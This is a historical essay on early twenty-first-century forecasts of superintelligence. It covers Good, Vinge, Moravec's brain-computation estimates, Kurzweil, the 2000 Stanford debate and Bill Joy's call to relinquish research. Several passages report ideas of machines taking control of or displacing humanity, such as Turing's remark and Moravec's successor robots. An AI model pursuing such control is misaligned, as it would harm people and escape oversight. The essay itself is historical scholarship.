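# Early Twenty-First-Century Ideas About Superintelligence and Their Reception in AI and Robotics

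## What was meant by superintelligence, and where AI and robotics stood in 2000

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence far above the human level. Between about 1998 and 2014, a small number of roboticists, inventors, philosophers and independent writers argued that machines would reach it within decades, and some wanted people to start preparing immediately. Most established researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics disagreed. They thought the prospect was remote, too vague to study, or a distraction from more immediate problems. Some of the disagreement arose because writers used the same terms in different senses.

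### Superintelligence, human-level AI and narrow AI

The most important definition here comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excluded both because they are not intellects and do much worse than one person at many tasks. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. He left open what a superintelligence would consist of (a digital computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious.

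In August 1998 Bostrom posted a second version to a mailing list for followers of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) separated weak from strong superintelligence. The weak kind is a human-like mind that runs faster, for example one that thinks a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period. The strong kind would also be better in quality, as a human brain is better than a dog's however fast the dog's brain runs. He conceded that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

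Human-level AI, which many authors call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It refers to a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a person can. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising speech, and almost everything that AI laboratories produced around 2000 was narrow. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, complained in *Artificial Intelligence* (2006) that mainstream work dealt with domain-specific problems when it should have aimed at general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment.

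Bostrom expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be short. If processor speed doubled every eighteen months, a human-level program would become weakly superintelligent after a few hardware upgrades, even if nobody improved the software. Engineers might also copy skills between machines, so that each new system started where the best earlier one had stopped, whereas every human expert has to train from the beginning. Investment would also rise sharply, because each further improvement would be worth much more. Faster hardware alone would only make a mind faster. To explain how AI could also become better at thinking, Bostrom relied on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, an idea that was by then more than thirty years old.

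### Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity

Alan Turing suggested something like superintelligence in 1951. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The argument is usually traced, however, to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. The paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

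I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than any human engineer, but leaves open whether it could design something better than itself, and if so, how much better and how quickly. Much of the later disagreement was about these questions. Good called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected it to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the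 twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. According to his own list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first printed piece on the subject appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He presented the influential version at the VISION-21 Symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Aware that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

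By "singularity" Vinge meant a point where existing models of the world have to be thrown away. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the same word decades earlier, in a remark about accelerating technology, though von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge the superhuman intellect was the essence of the matter. He listed four ways in which it might arise:

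- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the people using them count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depended largely on better hardware, and his main evidence was that hardware had been improving steadily. He also thought no ban would hold, because every advance in automation gave a military or economic advantage to whoever had it.

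Vinge allowed that he might be wrong and described how. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, the computers of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, as designers failed to automate their increasingly complex work, and superintelligence would never emerge.

Many authors took up the word "singularity" after 1993, and not always in Vinge's sense. Amnon Eden, who ran a London think tank called the Sapience Project, tried to find what their accounts had in common. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the twenty-first century share three elements:

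- **Acceleration**: some quantity grows at an increasing rate. Authors differ on the quantity, which may be intelligence itself, computing power per dollar or economic output.
- **Discontinuity**: the growth leads to a turning point in human history, which may last a few hours or several decades. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.
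- **Superintelligence**: minds appear that are so far above the human range that IQ and similar measures lose their meaning.

A person could accept some elements of the singularity without the others, and so could take superintelligence seriously while rejecting the singularity. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepted acceleration and expected superintelligence, but saw no reason to treat its arrival as more important than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. Von Neumann's remark includes acceleration and discontinuity but, on Vinge's reading, not superintelligence.

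Eden also distinguished two scenarios by who becomes superintelligent. In one it is a machine, which writers often present as a grave danger. In the other, people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing, and writers are usually hopeful. This second route is called intelligence amplification. Vinge discussed both in 1993 and thought amplification was much easier, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Bostrom wrote that many transhumanists hoped to become superintelligences themselves. Eden thought that using one word for both scenarios caused endless confusion, especially in the press.

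### What the AI winters left behind

AI researchers heard these claims knowing that the field's founders had made very similar ones. Herbert Simon, one of those founders, declared in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function within organisations, but nothing of the kind had happened by 1985. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), part of a series of columns on this history for *Communications of the ACM*.

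An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it decline. The conventional history has two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Haigh disputes the first because AI was growing as a discipline. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973, when a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill appeared in Britain, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that depended on defence money may well have suffered.

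Nobody disputes the later collapse, which followed a boom in the 1980s. Investors and governments put large sums into expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes the best-known one, XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' computer orders into manufacturing configurations. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described to his colleagues a worst case in which self-driving vehicles fail to work, start-ups go under, funding stops, and everybody hurriedly renames their research. He thought this unlikely. By the end of 1987 the Pentagon's research agency had abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, and the market for expert systems soon proved unsustainable.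 By Haigh's account, a two-decade slump followed, at least in the United States and Britain.

Bostrom read the same history differently. He argued that early AI could not have succeeded, because its computers were far too weak, citing figures from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. AI groups of the mid-1960s had used machines costing $10 million, but by the 1990s many worked on personal computers that cost a few thousand. Budgets had shrunk as fast as computers improved, so the speed available to researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) for decades, then passed 100 MIPS by 1997. Bostrom concluded that AI was harder than its pioneers had supposed, but that the disappointments were no reason to think it impossible.

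That is a fair answer to anyone who argued that AI had failed and therefore always would, but it does not fully explain the 1980s. Companies gave up expert systems largely because the rules needed so much human upkeep. By 1989, Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Cyc, a project to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading, fell short partly because its builders could not make that knowledge into one consistent body. Faster processors would not have solved either problem.

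### The two professions around 2000

By 2000 AI was a smaller, less fashionable and more varied field than it had been in the mid-1980s. Haigh's *Between the Booms* reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its low around 1999. Researchers had lost faith in hand-written rules and turned more to statistics. Judea Pearl of the University of California had shown how to represent a system's beliefs as a network of probabilities that changes as new data arrive. The standard textbook, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995, gave such methods special attention. Speech recognition improved when engineers stopped encoding the rules of language and trained models on large collections of text. By the end of the 1990s a home computer could transcribe continuous speech. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections,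 were reading the digits on bank cheques from 1996 but remained a marginal interest until the 2010s.

Older robots such as Shakey, built in the 1960s, turned their sensor readings into a model of their surroundings, planned a course of action inside that model and then tried to carry it out. Rodney Brooks, who became head of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1997, rejected this approach. He pointed out that insects move fluidly and collaborate on complex tasks with tiny brains, and he wanted robots to get their intelligence from direct interaction with the world. The view that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts is called embodiment. The products of this approach were modest. Sony introduced a robot dog, Aibo, in 1999, and students programmed it to play football. iRobot, which Brooks founded with his students, had put millions of robotic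 vacuum cleaners into homes by the early 2000s.

Few people in either profession spoke of building a human-level machine. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," Brooks had written in 1991, as quoted by Haigh. Brooks criticised what he saw as a retreat into specialised subproblems, but it also made professional sense. The name "artificial intelligence" carried such a stigma that specialists in neural networks preferred to call their work machine learning. In *Routes to the Summit*, Nils Nilsson of Stanford University, who had been in the field since its early decades, compared human-level AI to an unconquered peak. Bostrom sensed a new optimism in 1998, but even he observed that longtime experts were wary of underestimating the difficulties again.

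In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Most experts in the 1970s had not expected a machine to play at that level any time soon. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its win was a triumph of narrow AI and little evidence of progress toward general AI. According to Eden, textbooks tend to define AI by whatever is currently difficult but solvable, so a feat loses its standing once a machine has performed it, and critics then dismiss the system as narrow, rigid and brittle. Eden was writing almost twenty years after the match and found this habit unhelpful, so his account is not a record of what researchers said in 1997. The conference figures do fit his account, though, since attendance reached its low point about two years after Kasparov lost.

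### Four positions

Four broad positions emerged. The forecasters, chiefly Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the early Bostrom, predicted from trends in computing power that machines would match people within decades. The advocates of preparation, among them the independent writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom again, held that work on making such machines safe had to begin long before anyone could build one. Mainstream AI researchers mostly replied that nobody yet knew how to build a human-level machine and that the field had more pressing problems. Roboticists tended to judge the question by existing robots, which still struggled with ordinary surroundings. Those who worried about ethics looked first at the robots people were designing and using, and in the early 2000s some of them named this study roboethics.

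The advocates of preparation added two terms. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to people even as it improves itself. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The forecasters and the AI and robotics researchers overlapped. Moravec, the leading forecaster, spent his career building robots, and Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute hosted a copy of Vinge's essay on its website. Bostrom published his forecast the same year he told the transhumanists that the issues "need to be thought hard about now". Professional opinion also varied. Vinge reports on a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, though a workshop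 on that subject probably attracted few sceptics.

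## The forecast that computing power would soon match the brain

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil claimed that a shortage of computing power had held AI back and would soon end, though they did not claim to know how to build a thinking machine. Anyone who could estimate the brain's computing power, and who trusted that the price of computing would keep falling, could work out roughly when machines would match it. The forecasters also had answers about software, but these were much less precise.

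### Why Moravec blamed slow computers

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from computer vision, his own field. A computer at 1 MIPS could track a white line on a mottled background, one at 10 MIPS could follow complicated grey patches well enough to guide a cruise missile, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs that read printed text had also improved as computers got faster. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, but programmers had to design detectors for parts of letters by hand. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec expected learning of all kinds to matter more as computers grew faster, because large programs have too many parameters for a programmer to adjust.

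If a machine's ability depends on its speed, AI's results were disappointing for decades because its programs ran at only about 1 MIPS. From 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, by which time machines were recognising speech and driving across country. Moravec knew that many experienced AI researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. He thought they were extrapolating from three decades in which computers had been too slow for the field to advance much.

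The journal printed comments on the paper along with Moravec's replies. The first came from Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, who thought Moravec's examples were selective (Hanson, 1998, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*). He said many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these fields obviously needed fast computers. They had chosen problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, and faster hardware would not necessarily help with those. Hanson also pointed out an awkward implication, that if speed set the pace of progress, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

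Moravec answered with a small model. It has 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation that costs as much per year as they do. The price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI arrives when each researcher has enough computing power, which happens in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the power of the others moves the date to year 19, and keeping only ten moves it to year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through all the trial and error in that time. He maintained only that speed was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", a narrower claim than the one in his paper. Hanson replied that a complete model would need to include the number of trials required, and neither of them had a figure for that.

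### The retina calculation

To estimate how much power a human-level machine would need, Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose job engineers had already programmed a computer to do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement, and so do robot vision programs. The calculation has three steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections a second.
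2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Ten million times 100 is a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The multiplication is correct, but the ratio in the third step is doubtful. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain would be 30,000 times as large. His ratio therefore requires a retina about a third of that area. A real retina lines most of the inside of an eyeball more than two centimetres across and has an area of roughly ten square centimetres. The brain is then only a few thousand times as large as the retina, and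 Moravec's method gives a few million MIPS. By his own account, the largest supercomputers of 1998 already had that much computing power.

Volume may also be the wrong measure. In the same peer commentary, the Swedish computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons, and noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. This smaller ratio would lower Moravec's total, but Sandberg mistakenly concluded that the total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that one large neuron with thousands of connections may do the work of many small ones.

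Sandberg's other, better objection was that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more for its size. He made a separate estimate from the cortex, whose cells form about 10^8 columns with about 10^14 links between them. Each link carries around 100 signals a second. If each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec conceded that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought his estimate could be either too high or too low.

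Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's chess playing was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were evenly matched. But Moravec had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency. If his estimate from the retina had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the chess match adds very little support.

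The estimate also depends on software more than it appears to. Dividing 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without modelling each cell. Engineers had such programs for the retina but not for most of the brain.

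### From computing power to a date

Once there is an estimate, the date follows from a short formula:

*year reached = starting year + doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available)*

In Moravec's account, researchers had 500 MIPS of computing power in 1998 and needed 100 million to match the brain. That is 200,000 times as much, or between 17 and 18 doublings. If computers doubled in speed every twelve months, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s, researchers would have enough power around 2016. A doubling time of eighteen months gives 2024, and two years gives 2033. Moravec himself predicted that home computers would reach the target before 2030.

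He deliberately chose cheap machines. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but he saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only when its "brain" cost about $1,000.

Moravec also argued that earlier predictions of an end to progress in chips had been wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers published many articles arguing that progress would soon stop, because the details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them and chips would soon produce too much heat. Manufacturers solved these problems and progress sped up, partly because solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. Similar warnings appeared in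 1996, and Moravec expected the same result.

Bostrom used the same formula with different inputs to estimate when the world's fastest supercomputer would match the brain. He started from the record of December 1997, 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. His lower estimate for the brain was Moravec's 10^14. He assumed for the upper estimate that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between them) per neuron, by 100 signals a second, by 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded down to 10^17, though his dates fit the unrounded number. He arrived at 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one.

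The table applies the formula to four estimates, including one that Moravec made in the 1980s by scaling up the retina's computation according to the number of neurons. All the dates are for the fastest supercomputer and are calculated from Bostrom's figure for December 1997.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
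| Retina scaled by neurons (Moravec, 1980s) | 10^13 | 2.7 | 2001 | 2002 |
| Retina scaled by volume (Moravec, 1998) | 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| Links between cortical columns (Sandberg) | 10^16 | 12.7 | 2011 | 2017 |
| Every neuron simulated (Bostrom) | 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

If two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, the dates they predict for matching it differ by only about ten doublings of computer speed. That is ten years if speed doubles every twelve months and fifteen if it doubles every eighteen. Bostrom noted that a tenfold error adds three to five years. The forecasters could therefore admit to enormous uncertainty about the brain and still expect the hardware within a generation. For the same reason, criticism of the estimates themselves, such as Sandberg's, could not change the predicted date by much.

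The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. If doublings took three years, the same thousandfold disagreement would shift the date by thirty years, and if they stopped, the machines might never be fast enough. Bostrom did not think Moore's law, the regular doubling of processor speed, could be used to predict much more than about fifteen years ahead, to roughly 2012. His upper date of 2024 therefore assumed the trend would continue well past the point where he trusted it. He also allowed up to another ten years for machines this powerful to reach AI researchers.

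Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how they changed. In 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10^13 and predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 10^14, and predicted a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

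Over a quarter of a century, Moravec pushed his forecast back by more than forty years, mostly because he came to expect less spending. The Apollo-scale effort never happened, and he turned to machines that ordinary users could buy. The last revision reflects better on his forecasting. He made the target ten times larger and the budget ten times smaller, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

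### Software, and Bostrom's postscripts

Bostrom agreed that hardware would not be enough. He expected researchers to find out how the brain learns and give a computer the same ability, rather than write a mind by hand, as the builders of Cyc were trying to do. The computer would need learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them. He doubted that backpropagation, then the standard method for training neural networks, would work, because it became far too slow as networks grew.

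The brain's initial structure was the greatest risk to the forecast. If each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, copying the brain would be hopeless. Bostrom had good evidence against this. When researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex when reading Braille. The cortex therefore seems to be a flexible, general-purpose system shaped by experience.

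Bostrom concluded that neuroscientists might know enough by 2012, then fifteen years away, and called this "a wild guess". The experiments suggest that there is less inborn structure to copy than many people assumed, but they are little help in estimating how long it takes to discover the learning rules. He had no trend to extrapolate, and his only comparison was with the previous fifteen years, in which computational neuroscience had grown from almost nothing.

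Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, made the same point against Moravec in the peer commentary. He thought speed was necessary but only a small part of what was needed. The earlier fifth-generation programme had promised machines that could make huge numbers of logical inferences per second, but achieved little. Nobody knew how a machine should represent complex knowledge, time or space, and many connections in the brain were still unmapped.

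Moravec replied that AI researchers still underrated scale. Nobody would expect human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is about a thousandth the size of a human's, yet researchers had been working with a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed. He expected engineers to develop the missing software the way intelligence had evolved, through many small improvements that were each useful. Companies would pay for these improvements because slightly more capable robots would sell better.

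Bostrom updated his paper with four postscripts. In October 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a supercomputer capable of 10^13 operations a second, in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, since IBM planned a machine capable of more than 10^15 operations a second for about 2005. He also switched to tracking how much computing power a fixed sum of money could buy, because designers were increasingly getting speed from many processors working together.

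By October 2005 the fastest machine, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. This was well short of the planned figure but above Moravec's estimate for the brain and within the window Bostrom had given. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also reported on Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, far above his own upper figure. That adds about six doublings by the formula.

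In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom qualified the whole paper. He had described it in the abstract as outlining "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He now explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that one could also make a case against. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent, but still thought people should take the possibility seriously. Advocates of preparation could still use this estimate, because their argument required only a substantial chance of early arrival.

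### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, developed a much broader claim in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to his law, people use the products of each stage of technology to create the next, so the pace of progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more productive, it also attracts more money and effort, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself.

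Kurzweil plotted the cost of computing back through the twentieth century and argued that Moore's law was only one example of a trend much older than the microchip. Mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors, and transistors to integrated circuits. Whenever one technology approached its limits, another replaced it. He therefore expected something to replace the flat silicon chip as well, though nobody could be sure what.

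Kurzweil's position is bolder than Bostrom's. Bostrom extrapolated the trend about fifteen years ahead and, beyond that, considered what was physically possible. Kurzweil assumed that new computing technologies would keep replacing old ones in a regular pattern, and he extended that pattern by half a century. His evidence was a long and fairly smooth curve, but a handful of past replacements can't guarantee that another will arrive on time.

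Kurzweil used the law to predict that by 2029 a machine would match human intelligence and pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person through typed conversations. He expected the singularity in 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed that of all humanity and transform human life. He thought researchers would develop the software by scanning the brain in increasing detail and copying how it works.

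Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec saw this as a disaster. Kurzweil thought people would merge with their technology, which would cure their diseases, extend their lives and give them experiences that biology does not allow. Moravec saw the machines more as successors. His 1970s essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* presents intelligent machines as the last step in a revolution in the nature of life that might completely replace evolution by random mutation and natural selection. By 1998 he was comparing the progress of computers to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess. He expected it to cover the peaks, the skills people are best at, such as social interaction, within about fifty years, and he advised people to build arks and learn to live at sea.

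### The Stanford symposium of April 2000

Kurzweil and Moravec both published books on the subject in 1999, and newspapers gave them serious and often favourable reviews. The reviews caught the attention of Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wanted experts to treat the subject with the seriousness it deserved, and organised a public debate at Stanford University on 1 April 2000 called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart passed on the announcement (Engelbart, 2000, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*). The organisers insisted in it that the two books were "not the works of crackpots", but called their scenarios surrealistic and often shocking.

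The audience filled the lecture hall and an overflow room. The Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), written by an audience member, put the crowd at 700 to 800. Kurzweil spoke first and presented his succession of computing technologies. Notes taken by the psychologist Craig Kaplan, which appear in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), record a prediction that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would be at least as powerful as all the human brains on Earth combined.

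That prediction depended heavily on the acceleration in Kurzweil's law. Going from one brain to six billion takes between 32 and 33 doublings. If a $1,000 computer equalled a single brain in 2020, its power would have to double every eleven months to match six billion by 2050. If it didn't equal a single brain until 2029, its power would have to double about every eight months.

In his talk, transcribed by organism.earth, Moravec said that he and Kurzweil agreed on almost everything except the route. Kurzweil favoured reverse-engineering the brain, while Moravec expected intelligence to grow out of useful robots. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, an early mobile robot, took about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. By 2000 research robots could run along corridors for about a day before they got lost or stuck. He estimated that 1,000 MIPS roughly matched a guppy's brainpower. That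 was enough for a robot to build a detailed three-dimensional map of its surroundings about once a second.

He planned a vacuum cleaner that would explore and map a house by itself before 2010. After that he expected four generations of general-purpose robots over the following thirty or forty years:

- the first, perhaps as early as 2010, would run application programs and have about the intelligence of a lizard;
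- the second, about ten years later, would learn from success and failure, like a mouse;
- the third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, including how people feel about things;
- the fourth would add abstract reasoning.

John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions through variation and selection), did not accept the timetable. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, written by an attendee, Holland said that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". He thought intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100. His example was the board game Go. Adding rows and columns to the board makes the number of possible positions grow exponentially, which cancels the benefit of exponentially faster computers. Looking further ahead in a game raises the same problem, because a player often has about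 250 legal moves. A program that examines every line of play needs roughly eight doublings of speed to see one move further.

According to Kaplan's notes, Holland also said that a lizard faces much more complicated problems than chess or Go. Evolving a program did not solve this difficulty, in his view, because the programmer still has to decide what counts as success and what environment to train it in, and often nobody knows how. He thought the field needed much better theory, and said that forecasts thirty years ahead had always failed except where strong theory supported them.

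This objection addressed the weakest part of the forecast, because Moravec and Kurzweil could show a long trend in hardware but nothing comparable in software. But Holland's example was less decisive than it looked, because it assumed that a machine would have to search through the possibilities. Moravec was counting on machines that learn, which might find a shortcut.

John Koza, who invented genetic programming, a method of evolving whole programs, had a different objection. He thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computing than evolving a single invention. He estimated the brain's power at 10^15 operations a second, between Moravec's figure and Bostrom's upper one, and called one second of this a "brain-second". Kaplan noted that Koza's experiments began to produce results comparable to human work, such as a circuit design that someone had already patented,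 once they used between one and three brain-seconds of computing.

The forecasters had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but Koza was asking how much computation it would take to produce one. A twenty-year-old has had about 630 million brain-seconds of experience, and the brain that learned from it took vastly longer to evolve. Moravec's 1998 paper contains a partial answer. Developers could train a program once, on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, and then copy the result into every robot. All the robots would share the benefit of that training, but the computation would still have to be done once.

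Nobody on the panel argued that intelligent machines were impossible or that Moore's law was about to fail. Its most sceptical members, Holland and Koza, disputed the timetable and the cost. According to Slashdot's correspondent, Hofstadter admitted that the lack of opposition was partly his own doing, since he had invited no serious naysayers. People in the audience disagreed about whom he had left out. One thought he meant opponents of technology, but *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a message to a mailing list that April, replied that the missing group was those who believe intelligence requires a biological brain. The panel's agreement is therefore weak evidence of how widely experts shared its assumptions.

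Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, accepted the forecasts and so wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Kurzweil made fun of him by reading out a fake press release in which Joy stopped all software and hardware development. About half an hour later, just before the debate ended, Kurzweil conceded that pressing ahead with everything without restraint was probably naive.

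## The case for preparing: give up the research, or build safe machines

Bill Joy, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro took Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts seriously and thought the predicted machines could destroy humanity. Joy concluded that scientists should give up some of their research. The other three expected that somebody would build the machines anyway, and wanted researchers to learn how to make them safe.

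### Joy's proposal to give up some research

Joy was an unlikely critic of technology, having co-founded Sun Microsystems and written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil at a conference, and Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Until then Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) explained why he now thought they might exist by 2030. He had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010, but progress in building circuits from single molecules persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. Doubling in power every eighteen months, computers would then be a million times as powerful.

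Moravec's book further alarmed Joy, who saw in it a leading roboticist calmly describing human extinction. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years after northern mammals crossed the new land bridge at Panama. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought, however, that taxes on the robots could support people for a long time.

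Joy's main argument was that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) might all reproduce themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, engineered germ or microscopic machine that copies itself can spread faster than anyone can stop it. These technologies would also be much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and closely guarded information. A small group might need only the right knowledge, which companies would be spreading because it was profitable.

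This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. One of Joy's worst cases was "gray goo", in which tiny replicating machines consume the living world, and such machines could be as stupid as bacteria. He was therefore more interested in stopping certain kinds of research than in designing a safe mind.

Joy considered two other responses. Some people wanted to colonise space, but most of humanity would have to stay behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, proposed a defensive shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the planet. Joy objected that an immune system can attack the body it protects. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment: limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge.

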